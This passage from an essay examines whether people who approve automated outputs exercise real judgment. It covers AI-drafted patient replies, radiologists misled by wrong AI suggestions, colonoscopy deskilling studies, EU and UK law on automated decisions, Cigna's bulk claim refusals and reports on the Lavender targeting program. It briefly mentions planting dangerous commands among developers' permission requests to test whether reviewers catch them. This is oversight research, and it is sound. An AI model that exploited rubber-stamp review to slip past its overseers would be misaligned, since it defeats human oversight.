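Even drafts without errors affect doctors' replies. In *The effect of using a large language model to respond to patient messages*, Chen, Guevara and colleagues (2024) had six radiation oncologists answer questions from invented cancer patients, both unaided and by editing GPT-4's drafts. The typical unaided reply was 34 words long, compared with 169 for the drafts and 160 for the edited replies. The edited replies were also closer in content to the drafts than to the unaided replies. Danielle Bitterman, one of the researchers, told TechTarget that human review is essential but not enough, because doctors who rely more on these models could miss harmful errors.

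A longer reply may well be a better one. The oncologists may always have wanted to explain more but lacked the time, in which case the drafts helped them act on their own standards. Or they may have kept the extra hundred words because deleting them took effort and nothing in them was wrong. The edited text would be the same in both cases, but the doctors could find out which is true by deciding what a patient needs to be told before opening the draft.

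The time savings are also uncertain. In *AI-Generated Draft Replies Integrated Into Health Records and Physicians' Electronic Communication*, Tai-Seale, Baxter and colleagues (2024) found that doctors with drafts spent about 22 per cent longer reading messages and sent replies that were about 18 per cent longer, with no significant change in reply time. Researchers at Dartmouth later used 146,000 messages to compare newer models' drafts with the replies clinicians had written. The Center for Technology and Behavioral Health reports that editing the drafts could take longer than writing from scratch, and that the drafts often failed to ask relevant follow-up questions.

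The questions missing from AI drafts are a problem for the doctor's judgment as well as for the patient. If a woman writes that her new tablets make her dizzy, the doctor may need to ask whether she has fallen. But if the draft only explains dizziness, kindly and at length, nothing on the screen prompts the doctor to ask about a fall.

### Autonomy within a field of skill

Buijsman and colleagues are concerned with people's autonomy within a particular field, such as diagnosis or auditing. One threat is that AI systems give no warning when they fail. Skilled people monitor their own thinking and slow down when something feels wrong, an ability psychologists call metacognition. A doctor with a broken stethoscope hears nothing and fetches another, but a language model writes just as smoothly when it is wrong, so the doctor gets no cue to stop relying on it and examine it.

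Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to grade 50 mammograms with suggestions that the researchers had invented but presented as coming from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the product a good reputation, but 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, reports that very experienced radiologists graded 82 per cent of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 46 per cent when it was wrong. Among inexperienced radiologists, the figure fell from 80 to 20 per cent. Software that was wrong this often might soon lose its users' trust, but the radiologists were all trained to grade mammograms and could see the images throughout.

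A radiologist who wants to find cancers but cannot tell when following the software helps has less control over whether she finds them, and so less autonomy. A blood test can also be wrong without warning, and nobody thinks that ordering one reduces a doctor's autonomy. But Buijsman and colleagues can answer that doctors learn when a test tends to fail and what to do about it, which they can seldom do with an AI system.

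Buijsman and colleagues also describe how skill declines with disuse. People may lose the knowledge they need for a task, or keep it but lose confidence in it. Their examples include auditors who had worked mainly with support software and did worse at audit tasks than colleagues of similar experience, and doctors who felt less able to diagnose after relying on such systems. A doctor who has lost confidence could approve a bad draft even when she sees the error, because she may assume that she is the one who is mistaken. People may also fail to acquire a skill at all. In one experiment, students gave specific and relevant feedback on each other's work while using an AI tool, but their feedback became shorter and more generic once the researchers took the tool away.

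The remaining threat is that a professional's values shift without her noticing. Buijsman and colleagues argue that a change in someone's values can be authentic only if she could in principle become aware of it, because otherwise she cannot judge whether it fits who she is. They think such changes are harder to notice and repair than lost skills, partly because anyone trying to recover her old values would have to contend with the new ones. For example, a family doctor might always have asked patients to come in when she was unsure. After two years of reading reassuring AI drafts, she might send most of these patients self-care advice instead and regard this as her own good judgment.

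The evidence for this part of the account is thinner. In an experiment by Vicente and Matute, people who had classified medical images with a biased AI system kept making the same kind of error after the researchers removed the system. But misreading an image is not a change in what someone cares about. The study of opinions about social media by Jakesch and colleagues comes closer to showing such a change, though its participants were not professionals at work. Unlike those participants, doctors still have their old replies in the record. The family doctor could compare twenty replies she wrote before the AI drafts arrived with twenty from last month, and decide which she prefers.

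### Colonoscopy before and after AI

The best-known evidence that doctors lose skill after using AI comes from colonoscopy. In late 2021, four Polish centres began using software that marks possible polyps on the screen during the examination. From then on, examinations were randomly assigned to be done with or without the software. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) covers only those done without it.

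The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. In the three months before the software was introduced, they found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 226 of 795 examinations (28.4 per cent). In the three months afterwards, they did so in 145 of 648 unaided examinations (22.4 per cent), according to Ynetnews' *AI use in colonoscopies may erode doctors’ tumor detection skills, study finds*. HMP Global Learning Network reports that the fall was six percentage points (95 per cent confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

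Despite the random assignment, this isn't a randomised test of lost skill, because it compares two periods and no centre went without AI in both. Something else may have changed over the winter, such as the doctors' workload. If the assignment divided examinations evenly, they performed about 1,300 in the later three months, up from 795 in the earlier three, and busier doctors may look less carefully. According to Scientific American, the researchers suggest that constant exposure to AI makes clinicians "less motivated, less focused, and less responsible" when they work without it. Detection rates alone are not enough to confirm this, or to tell whether a doctor has forgotten how to find adenomas or has become used to waiting for a marker to appear. A doctor who has become used to waiting might recover within a week.

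A Norwegian trial published in June 2026 found no such decline. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after their use of the software. They counted the examinations in which the doctors found at least one polyp of five millimetres or more.

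| Doctors | Finding counted | Before AI | With AI | Without AI, after exposure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poland, experienced | Adenoma | 28.4% | Not part of the comparison | 22.4% |
| Norway, experienced | Polyp of 5 mm or more | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Norway, inexperienced | Polyp of 5 mm or more | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

In the Norwegian trial, only the rise to 39.5 per cent was statistically significant. The experienced Norwegian doctors' odds of finding a polyp afterwards were 0.93 times their earlier odds, with an interval from 0.76 to 1.12. The gap between this and the Polish figure of 0.69 is larger than the Norwegian trial's margin of error. But the two studies used different measures, and the Norwegian count would not show whether doctors had begun to miss very small growths. The less experienced doctors were also gaining practice over the two years, which could have hidden some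 loss of skill.

Another difference, according to Pedersen and colleagues, is that the Polish doctors were still using AI in their other examinations during the months studied, whereas the Norwegians had stopped. Relying on the software might therefore weaken doctors' unaided performance only while they are still using it. Yuichi Mori, who worked on both studies, says researchers need to confirm the effect and have no established remedy for it.

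Patients may still benefit overall. In a Danish trial, *Improvement in adenoma detection rate by artificial intelligence-assisted colonoscopy*, doctors found adenomas in 59.1 per cent of patients with AI and 46.6 per cent without. If a clinic gained 12.5 points whenever it used AI and lost the six points seen in Poland whenever it didn't, its overall detection rate would rise if it used AI in more than about a third of examinations. This is only a rough guide because the figures come from different countries and patients, but it suggests that the benefit of AI can outweigh a real loss of skill, at least until the software breaks down or handles a case badly.

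### When the system is more accurate

If an AI system diagnoses better than the doctor who approves its work, she may serve her patients best by following it. The philosopher Joseph Raz gives a well-known account of when such deference makes sense in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986). He argues that one person normally has authority over another if the second would comply better with the reasons that already apply to them by following the first person's directives than by acting on those reasons directly. For example, people who take a dispute to an arbitrator expect the arbitrator to weigh the considerations they would have weighed. The ruling then replaces those considerations, because weighing both would count the considerations twice.

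Raz wrote about directives, but a diagnostic program only makes suggestions. *Epistemic Deference to AI* (Lange, 2025) considers the corresponding view about belief, that users should replace their own reasons with the output of a system that reliably outperforms them. The main support for this view is the system's track record. For example, a doctor might be right in 900 of 1,000 yes-or-no diagnoses and a system in 950, with each making mistakes independently of the other.

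| | System right | System wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor right | 855 | 45 |
| Doctor wrong | 95 | 5 |

The doctor and the system disagree 140 times, and the system is right in 95 of those cases. The doctor gets 900 cases right if she always follows her own view and 950 if she always defers. To get more than 950 right, she has to override the system selectively. If she caught 30 of its 45 correctable errors and wrongly overrode it in 10 other cases, she would get 970 right. Overriding helps only if the system is wrong in more than half of the cases she overrides. Without signs that the system is failing, she may do worse by intervening than by leaving it alone.

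Lange argues that users should treat the output as one strong reason among others, not as a complete replacement for their own reasoning. He thinks they should normally defer to a proven system but reconsider if the case lies outside what the system was validated for, the system shows recurring errors, a comparably reliable expert disagrees, or they have evidence the system probably didn't take into account. He expects this to slow the loss of expertise, because people must stay engaged to notice these signs. However, a doctor who has already lost some skill may be worse at noticing them.

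In *The Problem of Authority* (2006), Raz limits deference to matters where acting on the right reasons is more important than deciding for oneself. A woman could reasonably insist on choosing her own husband, even if a matchmaker might choose better. A radiologist doesn't seem to have the same claim to decide for herself whether a shadow on a scan is cancer. She reads scans for her patients' sake, and few of them would accept a missed tumour so that she could exercise her judgment. Deciding for oneself may well matter more when the question is whether to have another round of chemotherapy, but the patient needs to make that decision. Raz's limit therefore protects a doctor's own judgment less than it first appears to. It may protect how she breaks bad news to someone she has treated for twenty years, because finding her own words is part of what she owes that patient.

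Jovchevski and colleagues imagine a radiologist whose software labels a lung nodule benign. He notices that its edges are irregular and that the patient has smoked heavily, both well-known danger signs. He thinks the nodule is probably not benign, but he trusts the software over his own judgment and discharges the patient. They object partly because he can't properly justify this decision. Doctors in high-stakes work, they argue, owe patients reasons specific to their case, and the software's general reliability isn't such a reason. They also find his mistake more morally troubling than the same mistake by a fully automated system, because hospitals keep a person in the process so that someone will treat the output as open to challenge.

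A defender of Raz could reply that the system's record does concern the patient. If nodules that the software calls benign nearly always are, that is evidence about this nodule, and a radiologist who ignored it to express his own judgment would be putting himself before the patient. Whether he should defer depends largely on what information the software used. If it analysed only the image, the patient's smoking is new evidence and the radiologist should act on it. If it also had the smoking history, and has proved reliable with smokers whose nodules look like this one, deferring may be the more responsible choice. A radiologist who doesn't know which case applies has a good reason to order another scan.

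The defender has a weaker answer to the point about automation. A patient who receives a result from a machine knows that no doctor has looked at it and can ask for one, but a patient who receives it under a doctor's name reasonably believes that a doctor has already checked it. If the doctor contributed nothing, the patient has unknowingly lost a safeguard, even if the result is correct. The hospital could avoid this by telling patients which results come from software alone.

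Jovchevski and colleagues also argue that organisations can train people to stop seeing themselves as entitled to decide. If a doctor has to write a long justification whenever she departs from a recommendation, she will depart from recommendations less often, and she may eventually stop thinking it is her place to object. They and Buijsman's group discuss NarxCare, an American system that estimates whether patients asking for opioid painkillers may be addicted. Doctors who prescribe more than it advises risk being labelled overprescribers and losing their licences. Such a doctor may have the skill that the competence condition requires but not dare to use it. A change in how her employer and regulator treat disagreement might help her, but more practice at diagnosis would not.

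### Protecting the doctor's judgment

The simplest remedy is to have the doctor reach a view before she sees the draft. In *Who Goes First?*, Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022) had 19 veterinary radiologists read X-rays with AI support. Those who had to record a provisional finding first took no longer over the task, but they were less likely to agree with the AI, whether it was right or wrong, and less likely to ask a colleague when they disagreed with it. Recording a finding seems to have made them more attached to their own view without making them better at telling good advice from bad. The analysts who stated a preference and then gave it up had the opposite problem, so the effect probably depends on who is deciding and how forceful the AI's advice is.

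Designers can force people to pause before accepting an AI's suggestion. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested several such designs on 199 people choosing healthier ingredients for meals. Some had to decide before seeing the AI's suggestion, some had to ask for it and some had to wait 30 seconds. These people followed wrong suggestions less often than people who received a suggestion with an explanation, but they disliked the designs that worked best. A doctor with 40 messages a day would spend 20 minutes on 30-second waits, which would use up much of the time a drafting tool is meant to save. The experiment did not involve replies to patients, so the size of any benefit for doctors' messages is unknown.

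Jovchevski and colleagues recommend software they call reflection machines, which prompt users to think critically about a recommendation before accepting it. They propose this only for work without severe time pressure, and they support it more with argument than with trials. A prompt such as "What would make this advice wrong for this patient?" might have helped the doctors in Biro's study find an omission, but they would probably learn to dismiss it if it appeared with every message.

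Warnings could prompt doctors to check certain cases more closely. Software can already detect when a case is unlike a model's training data, and Buijsman and colleagues suggest alerting users when this happens. A warning can also supply a fact that changes the conclusion. For example, NarxCare counts painkillers that someone bought for a pet, so a note that a vet wrote the prescription would remove the reason for suspicion. Buijsman and colleagues acknowledge that evidence for such warnings is still lacking. Explanations, an alternative to warnings, rarely help people reject wrong outputs. In a study by Dzindolet and colleagues, telling people why an automated aid might err increased their trust in it, even though they knew it had made twice as many errors as they had.

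A more thorough remedy is to stop having doctors correct AI drafts. Buijsman and colleagues cite a Swedish breast-screening study by Dembrower and colleagues (2023) in which AI replaced one of the two radiologists who normally read each mammogram. The remaining radiologist and the AI worked independently, and a case could go forward if either flagged it. Among about 55,000 women, the radiologist and AI found 261 cancers, compared with 250 for two radiologists. The radiologist still read mammograms without a draft to rely on, so she had no reason to lose her skill. The hospital also needed one radiologist's reading instead of two.

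Patient messages are harder to divide between doctor and AI, because a draft saves time only if the doctor reads it instead of writing from scratch. A clinic could still withhold drafts for messages that mention a new symptom or a change of medicine, and supply them for appointment requests and repeat prescriptions. Where people and AI have to work on the same task, Buijsman and colleagues recommend regular training to maintain skills. A doctor who signs drafts might answer one morning's messages a month unaided, then compare her replies with the software's drafts. She would stay in practice, and would see from the comparison which kinds of error she had stopped noticing.

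## Credit scores and insurance refusals signed by a person

People who sign loan and insurance refusals usually don't meet the applicant, but their signature can change the applicant's legal rights. The European Union gives people extra protection against decisions that a computer makes alone. Applicants may lose that protection if an employee's approval counts as a human decision. A lender therefore has a reason to keep an approver even if the approver contributes nothing to the decision.

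### Decisions "based solely on automated processing"

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's main law on personal data, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" that has legal or similarly significant effects on them. One example in the regulation's preamble is the automatic refusal of an online credit application. A company may make such a decision only if a contract requires it, a law authorises it or the person has explicitly consented. The person can then normally demand that a human intervene, state their view and contest the decision. They can also ask for meaningful information about the logic involved.

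The EU's data protection authorities said in 2018 guidelines that a company cannot escape Article 22 with a token reviewer, so a decision can count as "solely" automated even if a person took part. Otherwise, a single click would remove these protections. The reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision, and should consider all the relevant data.

### The SCHUFA judgment

In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually known as the SCHUFA judgment, the Court of Justice of the European Union considered a case in which a lender relied on a score from SCHUFA, a German credit agency. SCHUFA estimates how likely people are to repay a loan based on how others with similar characteristics behaved.

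A lender turned down a woman, whom the judgment calls OQ, after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA. She asked SCHUFA what data it held and told it to erase entries she believed were wrong. SCHUFA gave her the score and a broad outline of its methods, but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It said that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions. The data protection commissioner for the state of Hesse declined to act against SCHUFA, so OQ went to the administrative court in Wiesbaden. That court asked the Court of Justice whether calculating the score could itself be an automated decision.

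Article 22 applies only if there is a decision, it is solely automated, and it has legal or similarly significant effects. The Court of Justice held that "decision" is broad enough to include calculating a score. Nobody disputed that SCHUFA's software did this automatically. Whether the score had significant effects depended on what lenders did with it, and the Wiesbaden court had found that banks almost always refuse a loan when the score is too low. The Court of Justice concluded that the score is itself an automated decision when a lender "draws strongly" on it. Calculating the score is then unlawful unless an exception applies.

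The judges were also concerned about a gap in protection that would leave OQ with a right to an explanation but no way to get one. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, SCHUFA would not have to explain the score, because it would not have made a decision. The bank could not explain it either, because banks generally don't know how SCHUFA arrives at its scores.

As Verfassungsblog (2023) points out, the judges relied on the Wiesbaden court's description of how lenders behave. They gave no figure for how often a lender must follow a score to count as drawing on it "strongly". They also sent the case back to Wiesbaden, where, according to the law firm Michalsons, the court had to decide whether German law contains an exception that permits this kind of scoring.

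*Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors*, a Law360 article by lawyers, interprets the ruling to mean that human involvement at the banks made no difference, because their staff nearly always followed the score. But as with developers' permission requests, a high rate of agreement does not show whether the people approving used their own judgment. The rate of agreement is still a reasonable way to decide who owes the applicant an explanation, since she needs the same information from SCHUFA however carefully the bank's staff consider her score.

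The judges stressed that their case involved three parties. When a bank's own software drafts a refusal and a bank employee approves it, one company holds all the information and the gap in protection largely disappears. A court would then probably have to decide whether the employee's approval was more than a formality.

### Cigna's bulk refusals

In March 2023 ProPublica, an American investigative newsroom, and The Capitol Forum published *How Cigna Saves Millions by Having Its Doctors Reject Claims Without Reading Them*. Cigna, one of the largest health insurers in the United States, had drawn up a list of tests and treatments that it accepted for particular illnesses. Its software marked for refusal any claims that did not match the list, and Cigna's doctors then signed the refusals in batches. Cigna called the process PXDX, short for "procedure-to-diagnosis".

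PXDX was a rule-based system, not a generative one. It matched codes against a list that people had written more than a decade earlier. In its answer to a later lawsuit, Cigna (2025) denied that PXDX is an "algorithm". The case is still relevant because software proposed refusals that went out under a doctor's name, which put Cigna's doctors in the same position as people who approve AI drafts.

Cigna's doctors refused more than 300,000 payment requests this way over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, according to the company's internal records. One doctor refused 121,000. A former Cigna doctor told ProPublica that it took ten seconds to submit 50 refusals.

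Former executives said that an ordinary refusal, reviewed by a nurse and a doctor, could cost a few hundred dollars to process. Cigna had therefore simply paid many cheap claims. In 2014 it considered adding a test for nerve damage to the list, estimating that this would produce about 17,800 more refusals a year and save $2.4 million. That is about $135 per refusal, less than a full review would have cost, so the savings depended on doctors not opening the files.

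Cigna called the report "biased and incomplete" and denied that its doctors rejected claims without examining them. It said that it had designed PXDX to speed up payment for routine screenings, and that the reviews took place after treatment, so nobody was denied care. Patients could still receive a bill.

### What a doctor can read in 1.2 seconds

Adults typically read English prose at about 240 words a minute, so a doctor could read about five words in 1.2 seconds. That is enough time to read a diagnosis code and a procedure code, and a doctor who knew the list well might recognise that the two did not match. No doctor could read a page of the patient's record or Cigna's policy on when it covers the test in that time.

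An average can hide some careful reviews. If doctors spent 0.2 seconds per claim, the rate the former Cigna doctor described, on 99 of every 100 claims, they could have spent 100 seconds on the remaining one and still averaged 1.2 seconds. But the other 99 patients would have had almost no review.

Cigna disputes the figure of 1.2 seconds, but the number of refusals sets a limit of its own. Two months contain about 40 working days. If the doctor with 121,000 refusals worked eight hours on each of those days and did nothing else, the most time she could have given each claim was

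40 × 8 × 3,600 / 121,000 ≈ 9.5 seconds

In that time she could read about 38 words, with no pause to think about them.

Cigna's best defence is that doctors and executives had already done the thinking when they wrote the list. A developer who sets a standing permission for a coding agent also decides in advance, and can govern her work well that way. But the doctors who signed the refusals had not necessarily helped to write the list, and a list can't include exceptions for cases its writers didn't foresee. Two former Cigna doctors also told ProPublica that the claims they received lacked basic information such as the patient's race and gender. A doctor looking for exceptions would have had little information to use.

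### The lawsuit against Cigna

Several patients sued Cigna in California in 2023. Both sides set out their arguments in the *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025), a court filing. The patients argue that Cigna promised them a decision by a physician and gave them "superficial rubber-stamping" instead. Cigna replies that its doctors looked at the procedure, the diagnosis code, the relevant coverage policy and other basic information, and approved a refusal only if they agreed with it.

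In March 2025 the judge dismissed the patients' claim for the benefits themselves. According to Cigna's summary, the patients could not point to any plan term that required Cigna to pay or prohibited a system like PXDX. He allowed some of them to continue with claims that Cigna had breached its duty to run their plans in members' interests and had violated California's unfair competition law. The dispute is now mainly about how Cigna reached its decisions. A refusal could be correct under a plan's terms even if no doctor had exercised any judgment about it.

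Patients may find it hard to learn how an insurer handled their claim. The US District Court for the Eastern District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2025) records that one plaintiff says he knew nothing about Cigna's PXDX system until he read ProPublica's article. According to Courthouse News, the judge removed three other plaintiffs because Cigna said their claims had never gone through the system. Bloomberg Government's *AI, Algorithm-Based Health Insurer Denials Pose New Legal Threat* notes that insurers have given the same reply in similar lawsuits and that patients can struggle to disprove it.

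No court has yet ruled on whether the doctors' reviews were adequate. In the *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026), filed in August, the parties proposed that the patients ask the court at the end of October 2026 for permission to sue on behalf of everyone affected. The trial is currently scheduled for November 2027. A similar case is under way in Connecticut.

### Legal tests of human involvement

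The United Kingdom replaced its version of Article 22 through the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, and the new rules took effect in February 2026. A decision now counts as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in it. Anyone applying this test must consider how far the decision relies on profiling, which means using personal data to predict things about someone. The Act does not define "meaningful", though ministers can do so for particular kinds of case. It also permits many automated decisions that the EU still restricts, if companies inform people and let them obtain human intervention and contest the result. Stricter rules remain for sensitive data such as medical records.

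Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires companies to build high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, interpret their output, override them, stop them and remain aware of automation bias. High-risk systems include those that assess people's creditworthiness or set the price of their health insurance. Article 26 requires companies that use these systems to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority. These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but the EU has postponed them, as the National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026). They will apply to systems such as credit scoring from 2 December 2027, and to AI built into regulated products from 2 August 2028.

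PXDX would probably fall outside the AI Act even if Cigna used it in Europe, because the Act's preamble excludes software that only follows rules written by people. Article 22 of the GDPR covers all automated processing, however simple. California's law on medical reviewers also covers simple software. Under that law, only a licensed physician, or another licensed health professional competent in the clinical issues involved, may refuse care as medically unnecessary. Since 2025, that person must also consider the patient's clinical history and circumstances when an insurer uses AI, an algorithm or other software.

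| Rule | Authority to change the result | Information | Time for each case | Competence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Article 22, with the 2018 guidelines | Yes | Yes, all relevant data | No | Yes |
| UK test | Not specified | Not specified | No | Not specified |
| AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 | Yes | Yes, mainly about the system | No | Yes |
| California | Yes, the decision belongs to the clinician | Yes, about the patient | Deadlines only | Yes |

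None of these rules sets a minimum time for a review, although time is the easiest of the four to check. Cigna already sent its doctors a monthly scorecard of how many claims they had handled. A regulator could treat a few seconds per case as strong evidence that nobody considered the patient's circumstances. Meeting a minimum would prove little by itself, because a doctor could leave a claim open without reading it.

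No rule in the table requires the judgment to be the reviewer's own. The AI Act comes closest by mentioning automation bias, but being aware of the bias does not reliably prevent it. Lawmakers have a good reason not to test directly for independent judgment. The analysts who worked with an AI agent were poor judges of how much it had influenced them, so a court would learn little by asking a reviewer whether a refusal was really her own decision. It can more easily find out whether she had the patient's file and the power to disagree.

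A regulator could also test reviewers' behaviour by slipping some clearly wrong refusals into a doctor's queue, much as Anthropic planted dangerous commands among developers' permission requests, and counting how many she stopped. That would show whether she was exercising judgment at all, but not whose values she was applying.

### What companies owe the person they refuse

Even a reviewer who governs her own conduct may treat the applicant badly. Rubel and colleagues adopt the philosopher Joel Feinberg's distinction between autonomy as the capacity to govern oneself, the successful use of that capacity, an ideal of character, and a right that other people must respect. The loan refusal left OQ's capacity to govern herself intact. It may have stopped her from carrying out her plans, but justified refusals do that too. Her complaint is mainly about autonomy as a right, because the lender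 and SCHUFA made an important decision about her that she could neither understand nor correct.

Rubel and colleagues argue in later chapters of the same book, *Algorithms and Autonomy*, that an automated system respects people only if they could reasonably endorse the rules it applies to them. Whether they could depends on how reliable the system is, whether it penalises people for things outside their control, how much is at stake and who bears the burden of its mistakes. One of their examples is a Houston school district that judged teachers by a private company's secret scores. The teachers could not check the calculations, much as OQ could not check hers.

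Rubel and colleagues also describe "agency laundering", in which someone distances themselves from a questionable act by attributing it to an algorithm. If the patients' account is right, Cigna did something like the reverse, using a doctor's signature to make a refusal determined by a list look like a clinical judgment.

By these standards, a lender can respect an applicant without having a person make the decision. Laitinen and Sahlgren argue that software cannot literally respect anybody, because it is not a moral agent, but that the people who design and use it have duties to ensure that it treats others properly. A lender could fulfil those duties by checking its data, explaining its scores and correcting its mistakes.

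Christine Susienka, in *Bearing the Moral Weight* (2026), argues that people are owed some decisions from a human being, even if an AI system would have reached the same conclusion. She relies on the philosopher Stephen Darwall's idea of recognition respect, the respect people are due simply as persons. She thinks a human being must "bear the moral weight" when a judge sends someone to prison or an insurer refuses to pay for life-saving treatment. Whoever bears it has to endorse the judgment as right for this individual and appreciate what it will do to the individual's life. An AI system can't do this, and an employee who merely reports its output doesn't do it either.

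Susienka believes that the person who hands over the decision to a machine loses something too. Judges who apply a law to a defendant in front of them have to keep asking whether the law is just. If they only pass on a machine's sentence, they may stop asking and lose some of the capacity for moral judgment that gives their role its dignity.

She sees human approval as a compromise and doubts that it would work. Employers and colleagues often press approvers to agree with the system, and an approver may end up mainly as the person to blame when something goes wrong. The Cigna doctors illustrate her point. Nobody could appreciate what a refusal would mean for each of 121,000 patients in two months. Spending even five minutes on each of the 300,000 refusals would have taken 25,000 hours, which is nearly 80 doctors working full-time for those two months.

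Her argument is stronger for some refusals than for others. She limits it to high-stakes decisions, especially those made by people such as doctors and judges, who already have particular duties to the person affected. A bank has no such relationship with a new applicant, and few people need someone to take moral responsibility for a decision about a 350-dollar blood test. She also goes too far in claiming that we can learn nothing about an individual case from statistics. Doctors rely on what happened to similar patients whenever they recommend a treatment. A loan officer who trusts her impression of an applicant is also generalising from other cases, often fewer than SCHUFA has.

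### Whether a fair automated decision would serve people better

Many people who have been refused a loan would rather have a reason they can challenge than a human decision. OQ wanted to know what SCHUFA held about her and to remove what was wrong. An automated letter listing the entries that counted against her and explaining how to correct them would have helped her more than a sympathetic loan officer who could tell her only that her score was too low.

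Human decisions can also be worse than automated ones. Susienka herself accepts that someone from a group that judges have long treated unfairly might prefer an AI system's decision, and she would not prevent them from choosing it. But software can be unfair in the same way. She describes COMPAS, a program that American courts use to predict reoffending, which wrongly rated black defendants as high-risk more often than white ones. Its makers reject many of the criticisms. The case for automated decisions therefore depends on whether someone outside the company can test them for fairness.

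Nick van Terheyden's experience with Cigna supports both sides. His doctor suspected a vitamin D deficiency and ordered a blood test, which confirmed it. Cigna, using its PXDX system, refused to pay for the test. When he appealed, a different Cigna doctor upheld the refusal because his records showed no earlier deficiency, although he could hardly have documented one without a test. Seven months after the test, an independent doctor read his medical record and found that the test had been necessary, and Cigna eventually paid.

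Van Terheyden gained nothing from the human signature on Cigna's first refusal, and little more from the human review that gave a reason for the second. Appealing to a reviewer whom Cigna did not employ did help. This suggests that a good right of appeal would help people more than having a doctor sign every refusal. The independent reviewer was still human, however, and could see that Cigna's reason made no sense.

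A right of appeal does little good if few people use it. Van Terheyden is a physician and was unusually persistent, but Cigna expected only 5 per cent of patients to appeal a PXDX refusal, or about 15,000 of the 300,000. ProPublica later reported on a letter to Cigna from the head of a congressional committee, who noted that about 80 per cent of appeals against refusals to approve treatment in advance had succeeded. If appeals against PXDX refusals had gone similarly, she argued, many patients were paying for care that their insurance should have covered. People with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal, so the success rate would be lower if everyone else appealed too, but not necessarily small.

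An insurer could deal with this by having doctors review a random sample of the refusals that nobody appeals. If the doctors overturned many of them, the insurer could correct the list and pay the other patients affected by the same rule. This would give most patients a better chance of a correct result than a signature made in 1.2 seconds. It would not satisfy Susienka in the case of a patient refused life-saving treatment, who could fairly expect a doctor to read the file before the insurer sent the refusal.

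## Military targets proposed by software

When Cigna wrongly refused to pay for van Terheyden's blood test, he could appeal. Someone an army wrongly selects as a target will probably never get that chance, so any check has to come before the strike. Diplomats and campaigners have argued for more than ten years about what that check should involve, often using the term "meaningful human control". Control in this sense is a relation between people and a machine, and an officer who approves targets may have either control or autonomy without the other.

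### The origin of "meaningful human control"

The British campaign group Article 36 introduced the phrase "meaningful human control" in a 2013 report on autonomy in UK weapons, according to *Human-controllable AI* (Liu and Xu, 2025). By 2014 the phrase was central to United Nations talks on autonomous weapons, which, once launched, select and attack targets without further human intervention. The principle is that people, not computers, should remain in control of decisions about lethal force and morally responsible for them.

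The group chose the word "meaningful" because an army can easily put a person somewhere in the process. *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) quotes an example from Horowitz and Scharre of someone "merely pushing a button in a reflex when a light goes on". Such a person is "in the loop" but has too little information and too few options to influence what happens.

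Supporters of the principle disagree about what else it requires. Asaro thinks an operator must decide on each attack shortly before it happens. Roorda thinks commanders keep enough control if they follow a proper targeting procedure, such as NATO's, before they deploy a weapon, even if nobody approves the individual attacks. Developers face a similar choice between approving each of a coding agent's actions and giving it standing permission. Liu and Xu add that the principle still has no agreed definition or place in international humanitarian law, and that the United States has criticised it as subjective and ambiguous.

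In November 2026, the parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty restricting weapons such as landmines and blinding lasers, met in Geneva to decide what to do about autonomous weapons. About 100 countries wanted legally binding rules, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them, according to Cyprus Mail's *Countries agree to UN talks aiming to regulate ‘killer robots’ by 2028* (2026). Because all 128 parties have to agree, they compromised by giving government experts two years to draw up an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding, according to News' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026). Some delegations would not accept the word "negotiate", so the mandate uses "develop", as Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact* explains. A month earlier,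 163 states had supported a General Assembly committee's call to negotiate an instrument.

Even a binding treaty might not cover software that only proposes targets, because the software lists names and does not carry out attacks. If an officer has to approve every name, a human formally makes each decision. To cover such software, negotiators would have to specify what the officer must do before approving a name.

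### The reports about Lavender

In April 2024 two Israeli outlets, +972 Magazine and Local Call, published an investigation into a program called Lavender. Their main sources were six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers who had served in the Gaza war and worked with AI targeting. According to +972 Magazine's *‘Lavender’* (2024), the program proposed people as targets. It learned the characteristics of known members of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad, then searched for those characteristics in surveillance data on most of Gaza's 2.3 million residents. It gave almost everyone a rating from 1 to 100 for how likely they were to be a militant. People above a threshold became potential targets, and at its peak the program marked about 37,000. One senior officer, identified as B., said the army lowered the threshold on days with too few targets.

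The officers said that about two weeks into the war, intelligence staff checked several hundred of Lavender's selections by hand and found it 90 per cent accurate in identifying links to Hamas. The army then let officers adopt Lavender's lists and told them, in effect, to treat a selection as an order. They did not have to find out why the program had chosen someone or look at the raw intelligence. For supposed junior militants, they checked only that the person was a man, on the assumption that the armed groups had no women in their ranks. B. said he spent about 20 seconds on each target and "had zero added value as a human, apart from being a stamp of approval". The army still required an assessment of likely civilian deaths, but two officers said it accepted up to 15 or 20 for each junior militant.

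The Israel Defense Forces (IDF) rejected this account in a statement to the Guardian, denying that it uses AI to identify militants or predict whether someone is one. It called the system "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence and said its directives require analysts to examine every target independently.

| Claim | Basis | The army's position |
|---|---|---|
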